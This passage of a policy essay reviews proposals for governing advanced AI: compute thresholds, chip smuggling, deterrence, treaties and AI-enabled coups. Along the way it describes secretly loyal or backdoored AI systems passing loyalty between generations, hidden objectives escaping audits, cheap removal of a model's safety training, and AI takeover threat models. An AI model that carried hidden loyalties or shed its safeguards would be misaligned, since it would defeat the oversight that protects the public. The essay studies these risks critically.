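With 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days. Sastry and colleagues assume a lower effective speed, 30% of the peak. At that speed, 10,000 chips would take about 390 days. At the rental price they use, roughly $5.60 per chip per hour, the run would cost over $500 million, so only a large organisation could cross the threshold.

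The calculation also implies that inspectors must know how the chips have been used. They can find the building by satellite and count the chips on a visit, but neither method shows whether the chips spent the past 290 days training one model or answering customers' questions. An operator could plausibly claim the chips were answering questions, since Nvidia and Amazon have estimated that this makes up 80% to 90% of the work AI chips do. Inspectors therefore need a record of use that the operator cannot falsify and a way to tell training from ordinary use. They must also be able to add up work on the same model at different sites. Otherwise, a developer could do half the training in one country and finish in another.

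Even then, the inspector would miss dangerous changes that take very little computing power. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model that anyone could download.

This access could expose trade secrets and customers' private data. Sastry and colleagues hope that new hardware will let a regulator learn only whether a computation followed the rules, but nobody has yet shown that this works at the required scale.

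They also worry about power. Control over chips could attract companies that want to turn the regulator against their competitors, and history offers plenty of examples of central authorities that suppressed dissent. They propose five safeguards:

1. Leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone.
2. Collect as little private information as possible.
3. Use these controls only for harms so large that punishment afterwards would be inadequate.
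4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
5. Write limits on the regulator into law, with judicial review, public reports, protection for whistleblowers and internal watchdogs.

The first safeguard would hold up best under a bad government, because a regulator cannot easily abuse laptop data it never collected. The fifth depends on the institutions that executive aggrandizement weakens. The list includes inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, and Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in one night in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues write of "(ideally legitimate)" authorities, but most of their safeguards work only if the authorities already accept limits on their own power.

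### What chip smuggling says about state capacity

The US attempt to keep advanced chips out of China is the closest thing to a real test of compute governance. The government has a strong motive, and one company designs most of the chips. By late 2026 the results were poor. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how Chinese firms get around the rules. US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

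Many of the chips seem to be diverted after a legal sale. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) recounts a CBS News investigation, which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (December 2026) describes five prosecutions involving relabelled goods, transit through Southeast Asia and companies that looked legitimate. The US Commerce Department has said it will require licences for shipments to five countries, except for firms headquartered in the United States.

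One inspection in those records involved 2,107 servers. If each held eight chips, a common arrangement, there would be almost 17,000 chips, which together could perform 10²⁶ operations in under six months. That much computing power can depend on one customer's honesty, though the chips were not necessarily all going to China.

We can't estimate from these cases what share of smuggled chips the authorities miss, and a rise in prosecutions could result from more smuggling or better policing. The charges are also only allegations. Still, the cases show that paperwork is a weak way to track chips, which, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for a border detector to find. Both main proposals anticipated this problem. Sastry and colleagues listed smuggling and remote rental among the ways around export controls, and later writers have suggested chips that measure signal delays to determine which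 country they are in.

Enforcement could be failing because officials cannot track the chips, or because people who could stop the violations don't want to. More inspectors and better hardware would help with the first problem. But in a November 2026 letter, fifteen national security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to suspect customers or had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations. An AI advocacy group organised the letter (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). If the accusation is true, part of the problem is that a powerful company profits from weak enforcement, which is an ordinary democratic failure. Better technology for finding chips would do little about that unless someone made the company use it.

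Smuggling matters less for a government that wants to regulate its own leading companies, since it knows who they are and roughly what they own. But more efficient algorithms gradually weaken even these domestic controls. According to a 2024 estimate, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations would become much easier to train, even if chips got no faster.

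| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 290-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,333 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,111 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 370 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 123 |

A fixed threshold can miss capable models even without further progress. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 4% of the 2023 threshold. The 10,000 chips in the example could do that many operations in under twelve days.

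Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most chips, so a government could keep regulating the leading developers, and that controls would delay dangerous abilities, giving society time to build defences. This is a good answer if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, as with military dominance, but a poor one if it begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a pandemic virus. In time, many people will reach that level without coming near the threshold for regulation.

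### A national project

People who agree that states should control powerful AI disagree about what states are like. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, portrayed the US government as slow to notice the danger but formidable once it did. He predicted that it would be running some kind of project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028, possibly through private companies, much as the Pentagon works with weapons makers. He argued that no start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies, and that the United States needed a large enough lead over China to give up some of it for safety.

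Aschenbrenner did consider abuse. He thought the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he preferred to trust constitutional checks that had lasted more than two hundred years. This gives some reason to trust a president over a chief executive. But the project would put the world's most powerful technology under the executive branch, which executive aggrandizement strengthens, and would keep most of the work secret from the courts, journalists and voters who might object. The long record of American institutions is also less reassuring now that measures of US democracy have fallen.

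The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has also suggested a "Manhattan Project" for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such a project would be dangerous for a different reason. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that China would not simply wait while the United States built a machine that might dominate it or escape everyone's control. Satellites could easily find the site, and many of the best researchers are Chinese nationals, whom the project would have to trust or do without.

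### Deterrence between rational states

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. They could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then use computer viruses to attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, they could bomb the data centre. Since each state expects this, none should try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

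To keep the standoff stable, the proposal would have states make clear in advance how they would respond to each provocation, put data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that nobody bombs a facility that only runs harmless chatbots. States would also track chips, mainly to keep the technology away from terrorists and small rogue states. The proposal's main assumption, which is stated openly, is that only "rational actors" have the capabilities that could upset the balance.

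A state is harder to deter when its leader can pursue private goals, even if the leader is rational. Let *q* be the chance that rivals detect and stop a superintelligence project, *G* the gain if it succeeds and *L* the loss if they stop it. A rational leader holds back when *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *G*, or when *q* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If *G* is 10 and *L* is 5, rivals need more than a 67% chance of stopping the project to deter the leader. Now suppose the leader has been dismantling the courts and expects to go to prison on losing office. Superintelligence would also remove that threat, so *G* might be 30 for the leader personally, even though it is still 10 for the country. Rivals would then need more than an 86% chance.

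Deterrence has one advantage over a national project when democracy is failing, because foreign saboteurs do not need permission from courts that a leader has captured. But they would act to protect themselves, so rival states would have little reason to intervene if a government used existing AI to spy on journalists and manipulate elections, and some of them might sell it the equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could build an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Stopping the monopoly would prevent that outcome, but not the slower decline that Bermeo describes.

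### An international ban

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as wishful thinking. They argue that armies want the same abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause, and that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. Later that year, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) on MIRI's technical governance team tried to supply what such a moratorium lacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

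The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of Biden's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and informants, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to the large sites. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could take stronger steps to disrupt a project that kept going.

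The same arithmetic shows how strict the monitoring would have to be. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could run unmonitored, would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit at an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each. But they would pass 10²², the point where approval is required, in 18 days, and the authorities would have to rely on the owner to ask for it. If a country expelled the inspectors from a site with 10,000 chips, it could cross the 10²⁴ limit in three days. With 100,000 chips, it could reach 10²⁶ within a month, leaving other governments very little time to agree on a response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories would give much more warning, perhaps a decade or more, but they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

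More efficient algorithms would soon make the limit on small clusters ineffective. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, then after about eighteen months the sixteen chips could train, in a year, a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or monitoring harder. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that its use can be monitored. It also considers that AI research is likely to be automated, which would make counting human experts less useful.

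Anthony Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives more authority to an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could lower the computing limit as algorithms improve. MIRI's team moved away from such a central authority. In the 2025 version of its plan, an international body coordinates, but the United States and China do most of the checking themselves because neither would trust anyone else to.

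MIRI's proposal resembles the deterrence plan of Hendrycks and colleagues more than the dispute suggests. Both plans include tracking chips, inspecting data centres and, as a last resort, sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also share much of MIRI's fear, since they think a full-speed attempt to automate AI research would probably end in loss of control. The two groups disagree mainly about whether rival states can make credible promises to stop. This suggests that political assumptions can decide which remedy researchers favour even when they agree about the danger. It is weaker evidence that those assumptions affect which danger researchers put first.

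MIRI's team kept promoting the idea in 2026 and published a shorter version, *Summary* (2026), in May. Abecassis compared the agreement to a defensive military alliance and cited former enemies that had joined forces against an urgent threat. When Scher and colleagues published the agreement in conference proceedings in July, they still wrote in the abstract that the political will for it did not exist. They hope that understanding the risk will give leaders that will, and they suggest smaller steps in the meantime. The notes to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mention that the 1991 START nuclear treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

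Scher and colleagues address the fear that a ban would help authoritarian governments. They admit that someone could abuse central control of AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, but they think the present course is much worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, they argue, between one and ten people might control it, with few ways to remove them. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would limit the risk of abuse.

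This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, would be accepting new surveillance powers now to prevent a dictatorship they think is distant or will never come. The safeguards also protect foreign governments better than citizens. Chinese inspectors would object if a US president hid a training run, but they would have no reason to object if the president used the rules to close a critic's AI company or investigate an inconvenient scientist. Whistleblower programmes are least reliable where speaking out is dangerous, as it already is in China and could become in the United States. As that happened, each side would have to rely more on spies, and the agreement would become harder to verify at about the time the other side had most reason to worry.

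### Bengio's network of democracies

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, plans for the possibility that a democracy will fail. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023), he expects that regulation will not stop every dangerous AI, because some countries will have weak rules and some criminals and armies will ignore the rules. He therefore wants a group of democracies to fund laboratories that would build safe AI systems to defend humanity against rogue ones.

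The laboratories would be nonprofit and independent of any government. They would share their results with one another but not with the public, since a rogue AI could learn from anything on the internet. Their rules would forbid them from using AI for military or economic dominance. A multilateral body would set safety standards and pool some of the money and computing power. It would have links to the United Nations so that rich countries did not keep all the control.

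Bengio prefers democracies partly because he thinks they make better decisions. He argues that dictators act too confidently on a single interpretation of events, whereas a democracy weighs many interpretations before it chooses. This describes a democracy at its best. Graham and Svolik found that few Americans put democratic principles ahead of party, which suggests that voters don't always weigh competing interpretations.

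His other reason for involving several countries is that a single democracy might collapse. If one member fell or accidentally created a rogue AI, he writes, the others would have AI of similar power and could keep it in check. None of the other plans addresses as explicitly what would happen if a democratic government controlling powerful AI stopped being democratic.

Whether the network would help depends on what a member could do with the technology if it stopped being democratic. Suppose that each of five democracies has an independent 10% chance of failing. If only one of them has the technology, the chance that an undemocratic government ends up controlling it is 10%. If all five have it, the chance that all of them fail is only 0.001%, but the chance that at least one fails is 41%. The network therefore makes it very unlikely that only autocrats have the technology, but much more likely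 that at least one does. This is safer than a single holder if four defensive AI systems can contain a fifth, but far more dangerous if one system can release a pandemic before the others react. Scher and colleagues expect at least some technologies to favour the attacker in this way.

The chances are probably not independent either, since a financial crisis or a successful populist movement can spread from one country to the next. Bengio describes the failure as "a significant and unusual political event", but executive aggrandizement is rarely so obvious. The other members would have to decide when a government had gone too far to keep receiving the shared research. They might put this off for years, because the government would still hold elections and deny that anything was wrong. Meanwhile, it could cut the laboratory's funding, replace its board or prosecute its director. The secrecy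 that protects the research from rogue AIs would also make this interference harder for the public to notice.

Bengio partly answers this by insisting that the countries negotiate the funding together and that the governance rules let them enforce the ban on seeking dominance. In *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), he calls for strong democratic control of powerful AI, whether companies or governments hold it. But each laboratory would still be in some country, and a determined government could send in the police.

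## Arguments that fear the people in power

If a government did send police to take over an AI laboratory, the officers would have to agree to go. Two newer threat models start from this kind of dependence. Both assume that rulers show restraint largely because they need the cooperation of people who may refuse it, and that AI could remove that need. One describes a few people suddenly seizing power, and the other describes almost everyone slowly losing influence without anyone having to plan it.

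Rulers need soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, discusses both needs. Soldiers have always been able to refuse orders and officials to delay them, but people lose their leverage when nobody needs their labour. In October 1973, for example, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line did dismiss the prosecutor, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new one, and he left office within ten months.

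An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how many people a ruler needs. Suppose a plot requires 20 commanders to cooperate, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that they all cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With only two commanders, it would be 81%. If the 20 commanders are replaced by 20 copies of one AI system that also has a 10% chance of refusing, the copies will probably all make the same choice. They therefore protect the public about as well as a single commander would, and the plot has roughly a 90% chance of getting past them. But if training raises the system's chance of refusing to 99%, the plot has only about a 1% chance, and the copies are a better safeguard than the 20 commanders.

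Real commanders are less independent than these. The political scientist Naunihal Singh found that coups often succeed because the plotters make victory look inevitable, which discourages everyone else from resisting. The need for human cooperation has therefore always been a weaker protection than the 12% suggests.

### A coup with few accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply this theory to heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society might handle very advanced AI, published the report in April 2025. They think a handful of people, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy by using AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

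Part of the danger is the amount of labour one organisation could control. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run the equivalent of between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) people. Even the low figure is larger than Britain's civil service, though AI may not become that efficient by 2030.

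The report describes three ways such a workforce makes a coup easier. First, leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. In one scenario, a country that fears a rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let him go ahead. Neither leader needs to be planning a coup at this stage, because any leader would find an obedient workforce useful. The workforce would still be there if he later decided not to leave office.

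The head of an AI company might also direct its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until governments and armies relied on systems that served him. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the deceptive AI systems of 2025 were crude and easy to catch, and that detection methods will improve too. But they worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access. In an experiment they cite, researchers hid an objective in a model. Teams that could study its training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. Whether auditors get that kind of access depends as much on politics as on technology.

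The third danger is that a few people could keep the best AI for themselves. Rising training costs leave fewer companies able to compete. The first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the rest. A government might also merge the leading projects into one. Executives or officials could restrict access to any project's best systems in the name of security.

Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. They think the most likely plotters start out wanting something much more modest. They also include people who believe that a global catastrophe will follow if they don't take control. This description fits the laboratory in Soares's case for a pivotal act. Soares would call such an act a rescue, but anyone who feared coups would see it as a coup. The laboratory's good intentions would not settle whether it was one, since plenty of plotters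 have sincerely believed they were saving their country.

Coups remain possible whether or not anyone solves alignment. If a leader seizes power with AI systems that only appear loyal, the systems may later take power from him. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that an attempted coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with enormous power and could hardly use other people to keep it in check. On this view, researchers who fear misaligned takeover should also want to prevent coups, even if they care little about who governs.

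### Older coups and backsliding in the report

Most of the report concerns new kinds of coup, but Davidson and colleagues also discuss traditional ones. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, nearly all outside mature democracies, and note growing concern about democratic backsliding. They expect AI to make both traditional coups and backsliding more likely, even if armies never automate their forces.

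Job losses and new political quarrels could cause the kind of turmoil that often precedes a coup. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies might have less reason to keep citizens prosperous. Cheap AI labour would also let a leader make full use of legal powers that the state has never had the staff to exercise, for example by investigating every opponent for minor offences. On this view, greater state capacity is a danger, though the plans for compute governance depend on it. The report warns especially about automation in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

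In the report's main scenario of this kind, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under one new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. With their help, he wins landslide elections, watches the population and prosecutes selected opponents. He then uses a crisis he created to claim emergency powers, and finally dissolves the legislature. Most of these steps fit Bermeo's description of executive aggrandizement, which Davidson and colleagues cite. AI mainly makes each step easier to take and harder to reverse.

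### Checks that a leader might remove

As safeguards, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies and governments agree on rules for using AI, that developers enforce those rules in the systems themselves, and that several independent groups have enough access and authority to notice violations and resist them.

Davidson and colleagues would put many of their rules in a model spec, a document that describes how a developer wants its AI to behave. They say AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties into AI. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup. To enforce the rules, they want developers to let outsiders audit their models and to design security that withstands even their own chief executives. They think legislators from all major parties should learn what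 the most advanced systems can do. They advise against a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers, though they accept that such a project could slow the race and keep models safer from theft. Aschenbrenner's plan for a government project could therefore reduce those dangers but raise the risk of a coup.

They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. But they argue that removing some would require another party's consent, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that others would be hard to remove without a good excuse. They also expect many would-be autocrats to be opportunists who won't attempt a coup unless it looks easy. They hope that powerful people will support the rules now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to break them.

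The point about opportunists is persuasive, because a check can deter someone even if it can be broken. The point about contracts is weaker, since a government can cancel a contract and buy from a more obliging company, or threaten the first company until it complies.

The rule that AI should follow the law also offers little protection from a leader who controls the legislature. Turkey's government gained its power over judges in 2014 by passing a law, and an AI that obeyed the law would have helped carry it out. Davidson and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, conceding that some steps towards a coup are legal and recommending a further rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. But someone has to decide which uses are partisan, and in a backsliding democracy the leader may have appointed that person.

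### What the 23% estimate means

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026), a pseudonymous post first published in Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

nonplus attributes most of that risk to routes in which a head of government takes part. The two that contribute most are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI, and a democratic leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of a company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

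The figures are mostly educated guesses. As nonplus explains, they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are gut estimates of narrower questions, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a question into steps can help a forecaster notice something they had missed, but it can also magnify errors. If someone thinks each of three steps to power has a 60% chance of succeeding once the one before it has, they would give the whole route about a 22% chance. The true figure is about 34% if each guess is ten percentage points too low, and 12.5% if each is ten points too high.

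The 8% also depends on an assumption about state capacity. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, is more worried about companies. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she observes that the leading companies were within a few months of one another in mid-2026, but warns that one of them could gain unprecedented power if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. She also expects countries to need AI to defend themselves against everyone else's AI. A government in that position might see that its main supplier was becoming too powerful and still be afraid to act.

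Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 8% was based on a belief that governments would stop four out of five attempts by companies. Someone who thought they would stop only three out of five would double the estimate to 16%. If the routes in the estimate don't overlap, that is slightly more than all the other routes combined, and company leaders would become the greater threat.

Technical beliefs matter just as much. For a researcher who sees an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives this century with alignment solved, the estimate adds 18 percentage points to their overall risk. For one who sees a 30% chance, it adds only 7 points, even if the two agree about every politician and company. A researcher who is pessimistic about alignment can therefore rank power concentration low without particularly trusting governments.

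### How extreme the concentration has to be

The threshold of 25 people is stricter than other definitions of extreme power concentration. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, has described the danger elsewhere without setting a number. In *New 80k problem profile*, she describes it as a small group gaining huge, unchecked power over everyone else. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she warned of a small elite gaining practical control over the world's political and economic decisions.

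All of these definitions exclude existing inequality. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says the three richest men are together worth around $1 trillion, and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

An ordinary autocracy also usually falls short of these thresholds. A ruling party with several thousand powerful members could abolish elections throughout a large country, and the world would still be far from having just 25 people in control of the future. Anyone who works only on the outcome that nonplus measures will see such a country as a possible route to disaster rather than a disaster in itself.

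Hadshar also argued that power could become this concentrated without a coup. In a scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, no soldier has to choose whether to obey an illegal order. Americans keep voting, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what to invest in and shape what people believe.

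### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower threat model, which may not involve oligarchs. It argues that people could lose control of society even if AI improved steadily, no system plotted against its users and everyone followed their own incentives.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The researchers think people have a less visible but more important influence because the systems cannot function without human labour and thought. They believe this influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever lived without it.

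| System | Why it serves people now | How AI could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do most of the work and spend what they earn. | Companies replace workers, who then have less to spend. |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and very harmful ideas can destroy the communities that hold them. | AI systems create, select and spread ideas themselves. |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. | AI companies supply the revenue, and AI systems do the work. |

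The most concrete argument is economic. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. If AI can do nearly all mental work, companies that insist on human staff and oversight will lose to companies that don't, and people will stop training for jobs they expect to disappear.

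As a cultural example, Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, and journalists wrote about it. Those accounts became training data for later models, some of which could then easily imitate Sydney. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, but the case shows a cultural pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily.

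Politicians might keep their offices but rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and carry them out. Citizens could find such a government efficient and even kind. But it would depend less on their taxes and military service and could more easily prevent protests, so it would lose little by taking away their rights.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but no longer decide where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they may be unable to afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Only the second directly threatens human survival, but Kulveit and colleagues regard any permanent loss of control over the future as an existential catastrophe. They quote a 2024 post in which Andrew Critch, the critic of pivotal acts, gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the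 Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction.

### Whether institutions correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to repair a failing one can create new risks. If a government taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, people come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. A government that protects the public from manipulative AI also gains power over what people read and hear. The failing institution can also influence the healthy one. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use their money to change both laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

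A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on this answer. Let *x* be the share of today's influence that people still have, and suppose it is the same in the economy and the state. Each year, people lose 2% of what remains in each. If the two systems don't affect each other, *x* is 67% after 20 years. Now suppose that weakness in one system also damages the other, and that the extra yearly loss is a tenth of the influence already gone:

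next year's *x* = *x* × (1 − 0.02 − 0.1 × (1 − *x*))

After 20 years, *x* is down to 38% and still falling. If lost influence instead provokes a correction of the same strength, the last minus sign becomes a plus. People then lose influence more and more slowly, and *x* never drops below 80%, the level at which the yearly loss and correction cancel out.

AI capabilities are the same in the last two cases, so the outcome depends on whether people who are losing influence in one part of society can still use another part to win it back. Kulveit and colleagues give good examples of influence running in the harmful direction, but examples cannot show that it usually will.

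*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms behind gradual scenarios, identifies another assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. But AI companies need investors, customers, electricity and legal permission to operate, and mass unemployment could make them lose some of these. The main answer in *Gradual Disempowerment* is competition between countries. A country that slowed down to protect its citizens might fall behind one that didn't, so its government would feel pressure to continue even if voters objected. Kulveit and colleagues say that solving this collective action problem would take international coordination. They think limits on AI will probably only delay disempowerment, and that nobody has a convincing plan to stop it.

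### The test from oil states

Political scientists have studied what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes. A "rentier state" depends largely on income from outside the ordinary economy, usually oil. Its rulers can keep taxes low and buy support with public money, so citizens have less reason to demand a say in government and less power to get one. Kulveit and colleagues, relying on a 1987 book about the Arab world, use rentier states as an existing example of what AI revenue might do, and Davidson and colleagues make the same comparison. Neither group discusses a later dispute over whether oil has this effect.

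*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argued that comparing different countries over fairly short periods had misled earlier researchers. A country with oil may be undemocratic for reasons that have nothing to do with oil, such as its history or weak institutions. It may even depend on oil because bad government has ruined its other industries. Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself as its oil income changed. They found no evidence that resource wealth makes a country less democratic.

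In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries below that level became democratic more than twice as often. With a $500 cutoff, they did so five times as often.

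Andersen and Ross attribute the difference to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to offer better terms. Most of Haber and Menaldo's data come from before this change, and no country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918. Andersen and Ross also reject a separate part of the 2011 analysis, which found that most of 53 resource-reliant states had become more democratic over time. It did not compare them with other countries, which had become more democratic by a larger margin.

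The reply is the more convincing account of recent decades, because the theory is about governments that control oil money, and most did not control it earlier. The date of the change is also weaker evidence than it looks, because six of the 11 countries that were already significant producers in 1960 were Middle Eastern. Something else that held back democracy in that region after 1980 could explain part of the gap.

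Even if Andersen and Ross are entirely right, their result supports only part of the argument about AI. They studied whether autocracies become democratic, while Davidson and colleagues worry about democracies becoming autocratic, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires established democracies to decay. Of the 11 early producers, Canada and the United States stayed democratic and Venezuela did not, but Hungary and Poland suffered serious backsliding without any oil wealth. This evidence makes it reasonable to expect that AI revenue would help a dictator stay in power, but it is much less clear whether it would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

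AI revenue now goes mainly to companies, as oil revenue did before the 1970s. If governments began to live on taxes from those companies and paid citizens an allowance, they would look more like the later oil states. This partly supports the warning that redistribution could weaken citizens politically. The companies would also have leverage over the government because, unlike an oil field, they could move abroad. But oil states have always needed human soldiers and officials. If AI replaced them too, the danger would be greater than the comparison with oil states suggests.

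### Where ordinary democratic failure fits

Turkey's government weakened the courts during the 2010s, even though it depended on taxpayers, soldiers and officials throughout the decade. This is a problem for the theory behind both threat models, which explains how far a ruler can go better than it explains whether democracy survives. Rulers need enough people to cooperate, but those people may be a loyal minority or a majority who like the leader. Graham and Svolik found that few Americans put democratic principles ahead of their party, which suggests that rulers can often get this cooperation easily.

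Rulers who depend on people can have a reason to control them. Kulveit and colleagues give public schooling as an example of states investing in citizens they need. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues, in one of the works they cite for this, that rulers often expanded primary schools after civil wars to teach obedience.

Defenders of the theory can reply that even unpopular autocrats have to worry about strikes, mutinies and uprisings. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have committed atrocities while relying on human labour, but they argue that such states eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic needs. AI might remove that last limit. Their argument is therefore about how bad and how permanent a tyranny could become. It barely addresses the years before that, when a leader needs only compliant legislators and tolerant voters.

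In the coups report, backsliding is mainly a route to power that AI makes easier. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* treats it the same way, listing military takeovers alongside leaders who use AI to entrench themselves. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, citizens lose political rights mostly because AI makes them less necessary, and no leader has to intend it. Neither model includes much about how backsliding that has already happened contributes to what comes next.

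Davidson and colleagues come closest in a footnote, where they cite research showing that coups are more common in regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. They add that weaker accountability could turn a democracy into such a regime. Their point is that AI might raise the risk of a coup this way, but the same reasoning applies to a democracy that has weakened for other reasons before powerful AI arrives. Such a country would have fewer of the independent courts, legislators and officials that their proposed checks rely on, and a president who had already filled the electoral commission with allies would not need to replace its staff with AI.

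## Arguments that institutions will adapt or that power should be spread

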